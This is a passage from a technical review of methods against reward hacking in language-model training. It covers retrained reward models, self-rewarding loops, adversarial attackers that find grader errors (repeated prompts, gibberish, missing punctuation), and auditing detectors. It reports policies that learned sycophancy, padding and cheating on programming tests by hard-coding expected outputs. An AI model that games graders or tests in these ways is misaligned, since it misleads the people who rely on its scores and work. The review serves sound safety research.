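Most of the gain in accuracy came in round 1, when the reward model first trained on reference answers. Rounds 2 and 3 together added 0.83 points. With about 4,700 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a standard error of roughly 0.7 points, so this is weak evidence of continuing improvement. However, accuracy on a separate set of 10,000 pairs also rose from round to round. A reward model trained on human comparisons for all 86,000 queries reached 72.34%. Training on the reference answers therefore gave about half the improvement that training on the other 66,000 human comparisons would have.

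Calibration got worse after retraining. When a well-calibrated reward model gives responses a 70% chance of being preferred, they are preferred about 70% of the time. The retrained models' probabilities were off by about three percentage points on average, possibly because GPT-4's answers are easy to tell from those of a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on such easy pairs encourages large score differences, which would make the reward model overconfident on closer pairs.

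Cheng and colleagues also tested several variants, including one that continued training the same reward model from round to round instead of starting again from the base model. By round 3, this reward model had an accuracy of 64.23% and a calibration error of 0.093. The variant produced the policy with the highest average score in round 2, so anyone comparing scores at that point would have chosen it, but it failed to align the policy in round 3.

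Removing the human pairs from the loss lowered accuracy to 56.58%, raised calibration error to 0.167, and left the reward model too poor to train a policy. Using the raw gap in scores instead of the Bradley-Terry loss gave 63.94% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.067. More training on the human pairs alone gave only 63.53% accuracy, so the improvement came from the reference pairs.

How much the retrained reward model helped the policy depended on the training method. After one round of DPO on Alpaca2, GPT-4 preferred the new policy to Alpaca2 in 74.2% of comparisons if the retrained reward model had scored the responses, and in 68.9% if the baseline had. With rejection sampling, the retrained reward model raised the share of wins from 35.8% to 36.4% and the share of losses from 20.9% to 21.4%, which is no real improvement. Because computing power was limited, the researchers ran three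 rounds of rejection sampling but only one each of DPO and RRHF. Over the three rounds, the policies trained with retrained reward models increased their lead in automatic scores over those trained with the baseline.

A simpler use of GPT-4's answers is to have the policy imitate them. An automatic judge scored Alpaca2 at 1.70 after imitation, 1.27 after one round of rejection sampling with the retrained reward model, and 2.09 after one round of DPO with that same reward model. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the answers are more useful for retraining the reward model than for imitation. But DPO scored 1.92 even with the baseline reward model, which was never trained on GPT-4's answers, so most of the advantage over imitation came from DPO.

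### Whether the reward model judged new outputs better

The accuracy figures come from a fixed set of Anthropic's pairs, not from the policy's new outputs. A direct test would have people compare responses from each round's policy, then measure how often the old and new reward models agreed with their choices. The paper includes neither this test nor a count of exploits.

There is also reason to doubt that higher accuracy on the fixed pairs carries over, because GPT-4's answers differ from Alpaca's in length, layout and phrasing as well as quality, and the reward model can reduce its loss by learning any of these differences. In the run without human pairs, the reward model trained on the same reference pairs but agreed with annotators only slightly more often than chance, which shows that the task requires little judgment of quality. Adding the human pairs corrects a preference for GPT-4's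 style only where those pairs contradict it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, found biases towards the styles of particular models among five high-quality reward models.

The automatic judges might not detect such a bias. Two of the three were reward models built from the same LLaMA base model as the tested models. Both trained on Anthropic's full training set, including the human pairs that the tested models had used, and one also trained on GPT4LLM, a dataset made with GPT-4. The third judge was GPT-4, which had written most of the reference answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that reward models and language-model judges favoured structured responses 89.5% of the time and verbose ones 60.1% of the time, and looks for the source of such biases in the training data. Judges with similar training data could easily share these biases. Human evaluators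 also favoured the new method, but they saw responses to only 100 queries.

Rejection sampling also optimized only weakly against the reward model, as it had for most of the Llama 2 project. Choosing the best of four responses corresponds to a KL distance of only 0.6 nats, so a policy might learn few exploits even if the reward model is never updated.

Cheng and colleagues compared three rounds of retraining the reward model with three rounds of training the language model against the baseline reward model, a comparison Meta never made for Llama 2. However, the baseline lacked both the updates and GPT-4's answers. Freezing the reward model after round 1 would have separated their effects. The round 1 model's accuracy was within a point of the round 3 model's, so the later updates may have contributed little.

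The paper acknowledges that it tested only offline methods and that PPO results would strengthen its case. It also notes that GPT-4 rather than people wrote the reference answers, that the method can't guarantee a policy will never produce harmful output, and that the effect of the violent and biased material in the training data is unclear. It gives no criterion for when to stop.

### Spreading out the scores on new outputs

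MetaRM needs no reference answers. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, start from the observation that, as PPO proceeds, a reward model gives increasingly similar scores to different responses to the same prompt. They take this as a sign that it can no longer tell the responses apart. For k responses from the current policy, they measure the spread of the scores as

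$$J=\frac{2}{k^2}\sum_{i<j}\sigma\big(|r(s_i)-r(s_j)|\big)$$

Each training step temporarily moves the reward model's parameters in the direction that increases J. It then computes the usual loss on the original human pairs with these temporary parameters and applies the resulting gradient to the parameters as they were before the move. According to Dou and colleagues, this gives more weight to human pairs that also help the reward model distinguish between the new responses.

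They trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model with PPO, sampling fresh responses from the policy for each round's reward model. Human evaluators compared the result with the starting model on 100 prompts per task. The policy won the following percentages:

| Round | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 | 44 | 54 |
| 2 | 63 | 65 | 57 |
| 3 | 72 | 69 | 63 |
| 4 | 68 | 65 | 77 |
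| 5 | – | – | 69 |

Performance on each task peaks and then declines. With 100 prompts, any one of these drops could be due to chance, but GPT-4's ratings peaked in the same rounds. Dou and colleagues conclude that the method has an upper limit that varies by task, and they used the best round when comparing it with other methods. In human evaluation, the method beat ordinary PPO on all three tasks. But they don't describe a run in which PPO continued for as many rounds against the original reward model, so some of the advantage may have come from training the policy for longer.

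The reward model was about as accurate on held-out human pairs with MetaRM as with ordinary training, even as the policy improved over the first three rounds. A reward model can apparently become more useful for training without becoming more accurate on old pairs, which is another reason not to read much into Cheng and colleagues' accuracy figures.

MetaRM has no information about which of the new responses is better. J uses the absolute difference between scores, so widening the gap raises J just as much when the worse response has the higher score. If the reward model overrates padding, spreading the scores could make that error larger. Close scores may also be correct. Responses became much more alike after PPO, by the paper's measure of diversity, and two nearly identical responses should score about the same.

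### Policies that judge themselves

A self-rewarding language model both writes responses and scores them. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of how to evaluate a response. They kept an evaluation example only if its scores matched a human ranking, so the method uses human labels at the start. The model then wrote four responses to each new prompt and scored each one out of 5, three times, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest- and lowest-scoring responses formed a pair for DPO.

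The paper reports three versions of the model, the first from fine-tuning and the next two from rounds of self-rewarding. As judged by GPT-4, they won 9.9%, 15.4% and 20.4% of comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo. Their agreement with human rankings of held-out responses also rose, from 78.7% to 80.4% and then 81.7%, although none of the new training pairs contained evaluations. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instruction to judge. But the share of responses with a perfect score that people had also ranked best rose from 41.5% to 44.3%, then fell to 43.2% in the last round. An exploit would do the most damage among responses with perfect scores.

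Meanwhile, the average response grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552 characters. The researchers acknowledge that this may have influenced the ratings. Three of them judged responses to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote each one, and their verdicts agreed with GPT-4's, but people can favour longer answers too. The researchers leave open whether reward hacking can occur in this setup. They stopped after three versions with the win rate still rising, so there is no evidence that the process had settled.

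*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added a third role to the same network. Besides writing and scoring responses, the model compares pairs of its own evaluations and picks the better one. DPO then trains it on these choices. The researchers, from Meta and two universities, started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model and ran four rounds. They also controlled length by choosing the shortest response among those with similarly high scores and rejecting the longest among those with low scores.

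The length-adjusted win rate against GPT-4 Turbo rose from 22.9% to 39.4%. A self-rewarding run with the same length control but no training on evaluations reached 35.5%. Average response length rose only from 1,943 characters after initial fine-tuning to 2,003 after round 4. The rule for choosing pairs, rather than a better judge, limited this growth, and responses grew longer again without it.

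The judge's scores drifted upward during training. When the model compared two evaluations with different scores, it preferred the one with the higher score 63% of the time in round 1 and 98% in round 2. Training on these choices raised the judge's average score for responses from the original Llama 3 model from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5 after two rounds. The original model was not changing, so the increase can't reflect better answers. With most scores close to the maximum, the judge was also less able to separate good responses from mediocre ones.

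*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* reports that the judge's agreement with human rankings improved at first, but the improvement did not last. In one test, where the judge picked its own best and worst responses, its agreement with GPT-4 was 64.5% by round 4, compared with 64.4% for the run without training on evaluations. The researchers trained on evaluations in only the first two rounds. They say a growing preference for whichever evaluation came first in the prompt had hindered further improvement in round 3.

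### How bias builds up over the rounds

Gains from self-rewarding can fade after several rounds in models of about 7 billion parameters. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, suspect that judging errors accumulate. When two responses are about equally good, self-rewarding still labels one as better, so the model trains on an arbitrary choice. They compare the current model's rankings with those of the previous round's model and soften the labels when the two disagree. This could catch errors that vary from round to round, but not a stable bias towards long answers, which would produce consistent rankings.

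The same paper proves that one version of the loop converges. In each round, the method chooses the labels that best fit the current model, then trains the model to fit those labels better. Both steps lower a loss that can't fall below zero, so the loss has to level off. But the labels come from the model itself, so a low loss only means that its predictions are consistent with its own labels.

A loop can also stall because it has run out of useful pairs. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, score the chosen and rejected responses in self-rewarding training of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The gap between the scores shrank by a factor of nine over four rounds. They also proved that the DPO gradient approaches zero as the model's internal representations of the two responses converge, so training then has little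 effect, whether or not the responses are good. They restored the gap by drawing rejected responses from the original model and chosen ones from a temporary, further-trained model. This method achieved a win rate of 29.4% on a standard chat benchmark, compared with 19.7% for ordinary self-rewarding.

Theoretical work suggests why a self-judging loop might strengthen existing biases. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a version in which the reward for a response is its log-probability under the current policy. Training makes likely responses more likely, which would help if the model's most probable answers are usually right and reinforce its mistakes if they aren't. *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (2026) cites a 2024 proof that a model's prior biases grow steadily when it trains repeatedly on its own outputs, if learning from examples in its prompt approximates Bayesian inference.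 The proof covers self-training without a judge, so it applies to self-rewarding only by analogy.

Updating the preference data each round does not necessarily stop a bias early either. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) tracked how often a policy's responses showed an unwanted bias over five rounds. Each round added comparisons of the latest policy's responses to the preference data and trained a new reward model on all of it. The share of biased responses climbed rapidly towards 100% in the first three rounds and more slowly in round 4. The retraining largely suppressed the increase only in round 5. By then, both responses were biased in most of the new pairs, and such pairs can't train a reward model to favor the bias. The policy's win rate also improved less in the rounds where the bias grew less.

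## Training an attacker to find the reward model's errors

The methods described so far update a reward model on the policy's own responses, so an exploit usually enters the training data only after the policy has begun to use it. Developers can also search for exploits in advance by training a separate language model, the attacker, to write responses that the reward model overrates. They then add those responses to the reward model's training data as examples to reject.

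### The early proposals

A system that trains on a reward benefits from any flaw in it, while the reward function is usually fixed and can't respond. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Dario Amodei and colleagues suggested turning the reward function into an agent that looks for situations the trained system rates highly and a person would rate low. This agent would have to be more powerful than the system it checks, "in a somewhat subtle sense", presumably because a weaker one would miss flaws that the system can find.

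Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, suggested training agents to find a reward model's weaknesses, much as companies employ red teams to break into their own systems. In one of their examples of such a weakness, an agent trained on an Atari game with a frozen reward model earned more and more predicted reward while its real score fell sharply. The user would review each failure the agents found and add it to the feedback data. They warned that even if this worked, it might require more data than anyone could practically collect.

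### How Adv-RM builds an attack

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) replaced the human reviewer with a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, applies to open-ended responses, whereas earlier adversarial training of graders, in prover-verifier games, needed tasks whose answers a rule can check.

Call the reward model under attack R₁ and the second one R₂. Both score every response, on scales adjusted to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. If R₁ gives a response a good score and R₂ gives it a very low one, Bukharin and colleagues assume that the response is bad and unlike R₁'s training data. The attacker's reward is

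$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\[2pt] R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The threshold T(x) is R₁'s average score for the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The researchers tried 8, 10 and 12 for λ. C is a penalty for missing the threshold. (The appendix lists C as −25, which would be a bonus in the formula as printed, so the intended penalty is presumably 25 points.)

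Suppose a user asks how to remove a wine stain, and the attacker just repeats the question. R₁ scores this response at 0.6, above a threshold of 0.2, and R₂ scores it at −2. With λ at 10, the attacker's reward is 0.6 + 20 = 20.6. If R₁ had scored the response at 0.1, the reward would have been 0.1 − 25 = −24.9. A helpful answer that both reward models score at 0.6 gets a reward of 0.6 − 6 = −5.4. Training therefore moves the attacker towards responses that R₁ scores above the threshold and R₂ scores very low.

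λ is large because an attacker rewarded only for disagreement could settle on good responses that one reward model rates as excellent and the other as decent. In simulation, the attack's success rate fell from 93% to 16% when the researchers weighted the two reward models equally, and to zero without the threshold.

After training the attacker, the researchers filter the responses it wrote during training. They keep a response only if it passes the threshold and its R₁ − λR₂ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above the mean for the starting model's responses. If that mean is 0 and the standard deviation is 9, the repeated question is 2.3 standard deviations above the mean, so they keep it. Because λ is so large, this filter mostly tests whether R₂'s score is very low. In the example, R₂'s score would have to be below about −1.7.

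Each surviving response becomes the rejected side of a training pair. The preferred side is a response from the starting model that R₁ scored above its average score for the prompt but below the attack. R₁ therefore ranks the pair the wrong way round, and training on the pair corrects the ranking. Nobody checks the labels, so the method avoids the cost that worried Leike and colleagues.

This is safe only to the extent that disagreement between reward models predicts poor quality. Bukharin and colleagues measured this in a simulation with a gold reward model. Disagreement had almost no correlation with gold score for ordinary responses from the starting model (−0.05), but a strong negative correlation for the attacker's responses (−0.70), where disagreement was much larger. They conclude that disagreement is useful for finding bad examples but is a poor penalty to apply throughout policy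 training, as some ensemble methods do.

### What the attacks found

The simulation used Llama-Nemotron, a public reward model with 70 billion parameters, as the gold reward model. The reward models under attack had 8 billion parameters and were trained on its choices. Under the strict criterion, an attack succeeds if R₁ scores the response above the starting model's average and the gold reward model scores it more than 1.96 standard deviations below the average. The attacker made four attempts per prompt, and the researchers kept the one with the highest R₁ − λR₂. The attacker succeeded on 92.91% of training prompts and 100% of test prompts.

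Other attacks succeeded far less often. Replacing words with synonyms or rewriting answers in another style never met the strict criterion. A policy trained on the reward model for three times as long as was useful met it on 2.85% of training prompts and 1.34% of test prompts. That policy often still wrote good answers with minor quirks, such as too much formatting. Adv-RM's attacker therefore finds much worse errors than ordinary training did. Teaching a reward model to reject repeated questions may not stop a policy from overusing bullet points, so the effect on policy training has to be tested separately.

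The researchers also attacked three leading public reward models. Here an attack succeeds if the reward model prefers the attacker's response and a judge prefers the other one. The success rates were:

| Reward model | Human judges | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340 billion | 79% | 76% | 82% |

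The human judges assessed 50 pairs per method without knowing which method had produced them. They found that overtrained policies fooled the same three reward models only 18% to 24% of the time. The two language-model judges' results differ widely for Llama-Nemotron, and Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may fool such judges too.

Each reward model had its own weakness. Skywork gave high scores to responses that just repeated the prompt, Llama-Nemotron to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest Nemotron model to responses without punctuation. Attacks involving Skywork transferred weakly to other reward models, and attacks did not transfer between the two Nemotron models. The lack of transfer between the Nemotron models is limited evidence that they differ, because Llama-Nemotron served as R₂ in the attacks on the largest model, so the attacker was trained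 specifically to write responses that Llama-Nemotron scores low.

### What retraining changed

To defend against the attack, Bukharin and colleagues trained their own 8-billion-parameter reward models. In each round they added about 1,000 attack pairs to the preference data, keeping those from earlier rounds, then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. On real preference data, with DeepSeek-R1 as the judge, the attack's success rate fell each round, and after two rounds the attack no longer worked.

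They then trained policies against the resulting reward models and, as a control, against a frozen conventional reward model. With the conventional reward model, quality peaked after about 50 training steps in simulation and 80 on real data. With Adv-RM on real data, policies stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps. In simulation, their best quality was only slightly higher, and their responses grew little in length. Retraining mainly delayed the decline, which is useful to a developer who can't tell exactly when to stop training.

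A comparison with another method, RRM, also helps show that the search itself mattered. RRM adds rejected examples too, but picks them at random from responses to other prompts. It was a strong baseline, but training with Adv-RM was much more stable.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) reports a similar benefit from combining several kinds of adversarial training. Policies trained on reward models hardened this way moved less per token from their starting models, and the strongest hardening led to the least movement. A language-model judge also preferred these policies' answers to those of policies trained on the original reward model. The smaller movement alone would be weak evidence of a benefit, since a reward model with less varied scores would also move the policy less.

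Adv-RM raised the score on RewardBench, a standard test of preference accuracy, from 83.29 to 83.99. Accuracy on difficult chat comparisons rose from 61.2% to 64.0%, while accuracy on ordinary ones fell from 97.2% to 96.1%. The researchers had used RewardBench to choose among checkpoints, so the overall gain may be slightly overstated. A test like this would barely have shown the improvement in policy training. MetaRM similarly improved policies without improving accuracy on old pairs.

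The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for conventional training. The total matches the sum of 32 hours for the first reward model, 224 for each of two rounds of attack and retraining, and 192 for the final policy, which includes no time for training the second reward model.

### Why the attack may have stopped working

Bukharin and colleagues stopped after two rounds, when their attack failed. This stopping rule is clearer than any in the projects covered so far, and it tests for new exploits as well as known ones. They also tried further rounds, but these improved the policy's quality only minimally, so stopping after two was sensible in practice.

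The final reward model may still have had many errors. Each round used the same kind of search, the same reward formula and an attacker that began as the same 8-billion-parameter model, so the reward model may have learned to recognise what this attacker tends to write. Also, if R₁ and the second reward model, R₂, both train on the attacks from earlier rounds, they will disagree less often, and the attacker will receive less reward even where both are wrong.

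Amodei and colleagues wanted the checking agent to be more powerful than the system it checks. Adv-RM's attacker had no such advantage, since it started from the same model as the policy and trained for about as many GPU-hours. A developer could test the final reward model with a larger attacker, a longer search or a different R₂. An attacker that writes only fluent text may still miss some errors. *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (2026) trained an attacker to produce meaningless text that a reward model scored highly.

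The measured success rates are also uncertain because DeepSeek-R1 judged whether the attacks on each round's reward model had succeeded. In the tests on Llama-Nemotron, it counted fewer successes than people did. If later attacks also fooled DeepSeek-R1 more often, the measured success rate would fall further than the true one. Even a rate of zero on a limited set of prompts can't rule out rare errors.

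The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) warns that a policy and a grader that adapt to each other may settle into a better-hidden form of reward hacking. An attack could therefore stop working while the policy is still hacking the reward.

### Errors that both reward models share

Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that Adv-RM can miss a bad response if every reward model involved overrates it. The formula even steers the attacker away from such responses. If R₁ and R₂ both give a padded answer a score of 1, the attacker's reward is 1 − 10 = −9, which is lower than for an average answer.

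Shared errors are probably common. The two reward models in the simulation were trained on the same comparisons and differed only in the random order of the data, so they would share any consistent mistake in the labels, such as the preference of Anthropic's crowdworkers for invented web addresses. Adv-RM is better suited to errors that arise by chance in one training run. The weaknesses it found in public reward models, such as a tolerance for missing punctuation, look like errors of this kind.

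A second reward model trained on different data would share fewer of R₁'s mistakes, but it might also disagree with R₁ for legitimate reasons, for example because its developers had different standards for length or tone. Adv-RM would then label some good responses as attacks, and nobody reviews the labels.

In simulation, about 1,000 attack pairs gave the best final policy, and using more made it worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the attacks are too similar, so the reward model overfits to them. This is plausible because reinforcement learning reinforces attacks that already succeed. Once the attacker can fool the reward model by dropping all punctuation, training does little to push it toward other attacks, and further examples mostly repeat that one. Each round may therefore fix a few kinds of error thoroughly and leave the rest for later rounds, if the attacker ever finds them.

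### Attacking a grader of reasoning steps

In mathematics, a reference solution can help determine whether an attack has produced an error. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, used reference solutions to train a process reward model, a grader that judges each step of a solution separately. Their attacker, the generator, rewrites a correct step. It gets 1 point if the new step is wrong and the grader accepts it, 0 if the grader catches the error, and −1 if the step is still correct. The grader gains 1 point for a correct verdict and loses 1 for a wrong one.

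An algorithm decides whether the rewritten step is wrong by comparing its wording, numbers and the order of its operations with the reference solution. Unlike Adv-RM's attacker, the generator can therefore be rewarded for an error that every existing grader would miss. However, the algorithm could mislabel a valid step that uses a different method.

Juneja and colleagues alternated between the two models every five gradient steps, rather than in a few large rounds, and kept one frozen while they updated the other. Half of the grader's examples were correct steps, and the other half were errors from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the grader wouldn't forget old errors. In one probability problem, the generator first miscounted the odd faces of a die, later misread a rule in the question, and eventually took a plain average where the problem required a weighted one.

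To evaluate the grader, they used it to guide other language models through five mathematics benchmarks. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest earlier process reward model, and 5.3 points on JEEBench, whose problems differ from the training data. The individual scores in their results table give smaller average gains, about 2.3 and 3.1 points. They also trained a 12-billion-parameter model on the grader's scores. Its accuracy on a standard set of 500 problems rose from 76.8% to 86.8%, compared with 83.0% when trained with the earlier process reward model and 80.0% when trained with a reward based only on the final answer.

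The reinforcement learning result is more relevant here, because policies can exploit process reward models severely. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) trained policies on competition problems against existing process reward models. The policies reached rewards above 0.9 out of 1 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems, and stylistic shortcuts accounted for 43% of the gain in reward. In Juneja and colleagues' run, by contrast, true accuracy improved. Their main results measure accuracy rather than how often the generator could still fool the grader, so they can't show whether the two had reached an equilibrium.

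The paper proves that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone, and that a suitable algorithm approaches this state steadily under certain conditions. But the proof concerns idealised strategies, and the paper states in a footnote that it does not claim to have found the equilibrium in practice. Even at the equilibrium, the grader could still have errors, but this generator couldn't exploit them any better than it already did.

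The trained grader still tended to accept solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions, for example by using a test for alternating series on a series that doesn't alternate. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the grader rarely encountered such errors in training because the generator had difficulty producing them. Consistent with this, enlarging the generator from 8 to 13 billion parameters improved results more than enlarging the grader did. Variety also seems to matter, since removing a bonus for varied outputs lowered average accuracy by about 4 points.

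### Auditing responses instead of retraining

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) keeps the reward model frozen and trains a separate detector, the Auditor. An attacker, the Hacker, earns reward for high scores and loses some when the Auditor flags a likely exploit. The Auditor reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability that a response is genuinely good. After a warm-up period, it updates only when its average estimate for the Hacker's recent responses is high, which suggests that it is missing exploits. It also trains on stored exploits that it still fails to detect.

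Ordinary policy training multiplies the reward model's score by a power of the Auditor's probability. In a test on 1,000 high-scoring responses, the reward model's average score was 0.91 for good responses and 0.89 for exploits, while the Auditor's average was 0.89 for good responses and 0.21 for exploits. If the probability is squared, a typical good response would receive a reward of about 0.72 and a typical exploit about 0.04.

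Beigi and colleagues also tested retraining, by adding the Hacker's responses to the reward model's data and then training a policy in the usual way. Together with a run on the original reward model, this provides a frozen control for three known exploits. The exploits are sycophancy (here, abandoning a correct answer when the user disagrees), excessive length, and cheating on programming tests, for example by hard-coding the expected outputs. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the results were:

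| Reward used in training | Sycophancy | Length in tokens | Cheating on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| Original reward model | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 198 | 36.4% |
| Retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Original reward model with Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

Retraining on the Hacker's responses prevented about three quarters of the increase in sycophancy and length, but less than half of the increase in cheating. Two other language models showed the same ordering. This is good evidence that retraining against an attacker makes known exploits less common, but that one round leaves many of them in place. Adv-RM did somewhat worse on all three. Beigi and colleagues attribute its worse results than the Auditor's to biases that its two reward models share, a limitation that Bukharin and colleagues had acknowledged.

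They describe a retrained reward model as a one-time fix that a policy can eventually get around, unlike the Auditor, which checks continuously. The experiment supports this only in part. The Auditor checks every response, but like the reward model, it is frozen during policy training, so a policy could in principle learn to get around it too. They also retrained the reward model on the Hacker's responses only once. Further rounds, each with a new Hacker, might have closed some of the gap.

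The Auditor treats a Hacker response as an exploit if the response outscores the answer that people preferred and its activations point in a different direction from the one that separates preferred from rejected answers. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this test can miss exploits that follow the same direction, or that come from faults in the preference data. The Auditor also generalised unevenly across kinds of exploit. Training it on sycophancy alone cut average response length from 347 to 178 tokens but reduced cheating on tests only from 61.3% to 48.2%, while training it on cheating reduced cheating to 19.6%. A developer would therefore need to know roughly which kinds of exploit to expect.

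### Adversaries that write prompts

In another family of games, the adversary writes prompts and the policy learns to answer them safely, while the grader stays fixed. In *Toward Optimal LLM Alignments Using Two-Player Games*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained the two models alternately, using scores from a safety classifier. On one set of harmful prompts, the policy gave unsafe responses to 10.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning, 9.3% after the game, and 4.5% when the adversary was also rewarded for varied prompts. They prove that the game converges, but only for policies averaged over all rounds and with perfect optimisation at every step. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) extends the approach to conversations in which the adversary adapts to each reply. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) studies how such an adversary's attacks become less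 varied during training, a weakness Bukharin and colleagues suspected in their own adversary. As with Meta's red teaming of Llama 2, a falling attack success rate in these games measures the policy, not the grader, so a policy that learns to exploit the grader would also appear to resist the attacks.

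## Simulated retraining with a known target reward

Measuring true quality throughout a training run requires a new batch of human judgments for every checkpoint. In a simulation, the gold reward model that labels the training pairs can also score everything the policy writes, with little more computation than it takes to run a network. Researchers can therefore plot the gap between score and quality at every stage of training, and repeat the whole process with a different random seed or retraining method. Bukharin and colleagues tested Adv-RM in such a simulation, and others have used simulations to study retraining itself.

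### Quality as a function of distance

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as their gold reward model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They trained reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs. They trained a policy against each reward model, using PPO without a KL penalty, and tracked the gold score as the policy moved away from the starting model.

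They measured this movement as d, the square root of the KL distance. Bai and colleagues had already noticed that reward rises roughly linearly with d. They explained that doubling a small change in the policy doubles the reward gained but quadruples the KL distance, so the gain is proportional to d.

Gao and colleagues found that the gold score, measured relative to the starting model, closely follows

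$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d)$$

The constants a and b depend on the reward model. The score rises, peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1), and drops below the starting model's once d exceeds e^(a/b). Larger reward models had nearly the same a but a smaller b, so policies trained against them could move further from the starting model before the score fell.

The constants a and b roughly correspond to two kinds of error. Random noise in the scores affects a. If noise accounts for a quarter of the variance in a reward model's scores, selecting high-scoring responses partly selects ones that scored well by chance. About a quarter of any increase in the score is then false, but quality still rises. The second kind of error comes from distribution shift and can make quality fall. Gao and colleagues think it accounts for most of b.

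The formula is an empirical fit, chosen after trying several on the data, and is not derived from theory. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it also fits DPO and similar methods, but a parabola in d fitted those runs about as well, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

### Splitting the distance into rounds

Gao and colleagues also used the formula to estimate the effect of retraining. They assumed that a and b stay the same in every round, and that distances add up, so that k rounds of length d/k take the policy to a total distance of d. Each round then raises the gold score by

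$$R(d/k)=\frac{d}{k}\left(a-b\ln\frac{d}{k}\right)$$

Multiplying by k and writing ln(d/k) as ln d − ln k gives the score after all k rounds:

$$R_k(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d+b\ln k)$$

Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k to the final score. Take a = 1, b = 0.2 and d = 100. One round gives 100 × (1 − 0.2 × 4.605) = 7.9. Four rounds add 0.2 × 100 × ln 4 = 27.7, which brings the score to 35.6. The whole curve changes as follows:

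| | One round | Four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gold score at d = 100 | 7.9 | 35.6 |
| Distance at the peak | 55 | 218 |
| Gold score at the peak | 10.9 | 43.7 |
| Distance at which the gain is gone | 148 | 594 |

Under these assumptions, retraining postpones overoptimisation but doesn't abolish it. Beyond d = 218, quality falls after four rounds too. (The numbers are only illustrative. A d of 100 is a KL distance of 10,000 nats, whereas Wolf and colleagues saw quality collapse in a first round of PPO beyond about 200 nats, or a d of about 14.)

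This conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions. For any R with a single peak, k rounds give k × R(d/k), whose peak is k times as high and occurs at k times the value of d. No policy could keep improving like that forever. Gao and colleagues say the result can only hold up to some number of rounds, partly because their formula has an infinite slope at d = 0 and so can't be right for very short rounds. They didn't run an experiment with several rounds.

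Both assumptions are also doubtful. KL distance behaves like a squared length, so the values of d add up only if every round pushes the policy in the same direction. Two moves of d = 25 in unrelated directions would give a total d of about 35, not 50. A reward model that has just learned to penalise the last round's exploit may well push the policy in a new direction.

The constants a and b would stay the same only if each new reward model were as reliable near the current policy as the first was near the starting model. If developers keep the comparisons from every round, the dataset grows, and Gao and colleagues found that more data reduces overoptimisation. But they found no clean rule for how a and b depend on the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. So it isn't clear how to correct the formula for a growing dataset.

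### Four rounds of retraining

In 2025, Wolf and colleagues simulated retraining with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model as the known target. Their policy was a 410-million-parameter model from the open Pythia family, and the reward models they trained had 70 or 160 million parameters. They built on the set-up of Coste and colleagues, who explain that the gold reward model is usually much larger than the reward models being trained because real human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture.

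In each round, the latest policy generated two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, and the gold reward model picked the better one. Wolf and colleagues then trained a new reward model from a fixed checkpoint and trained the policy against it for 6,000 PPO steps. Every 300 steps, they scored the policy's responses to 2,000 unseen instructions with both reward models. They ran every configuration for four rounds, with eight random seeds for all but one configuration. Each seed took about 35 hours on a single GPU, plus 18 hours for the gold scores.

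The clearest results come from runs that pooled the comparisons from all rounds and restarted the policy from the starting model each time. The gap between the average score and the average gold score narrowed each round, and the policy reached higher gold scores at the same KL distance. In round 1, the gold score collapsed beyond about 200 nats and became negative, but by round 4 it stayed positive even at high KL distances.

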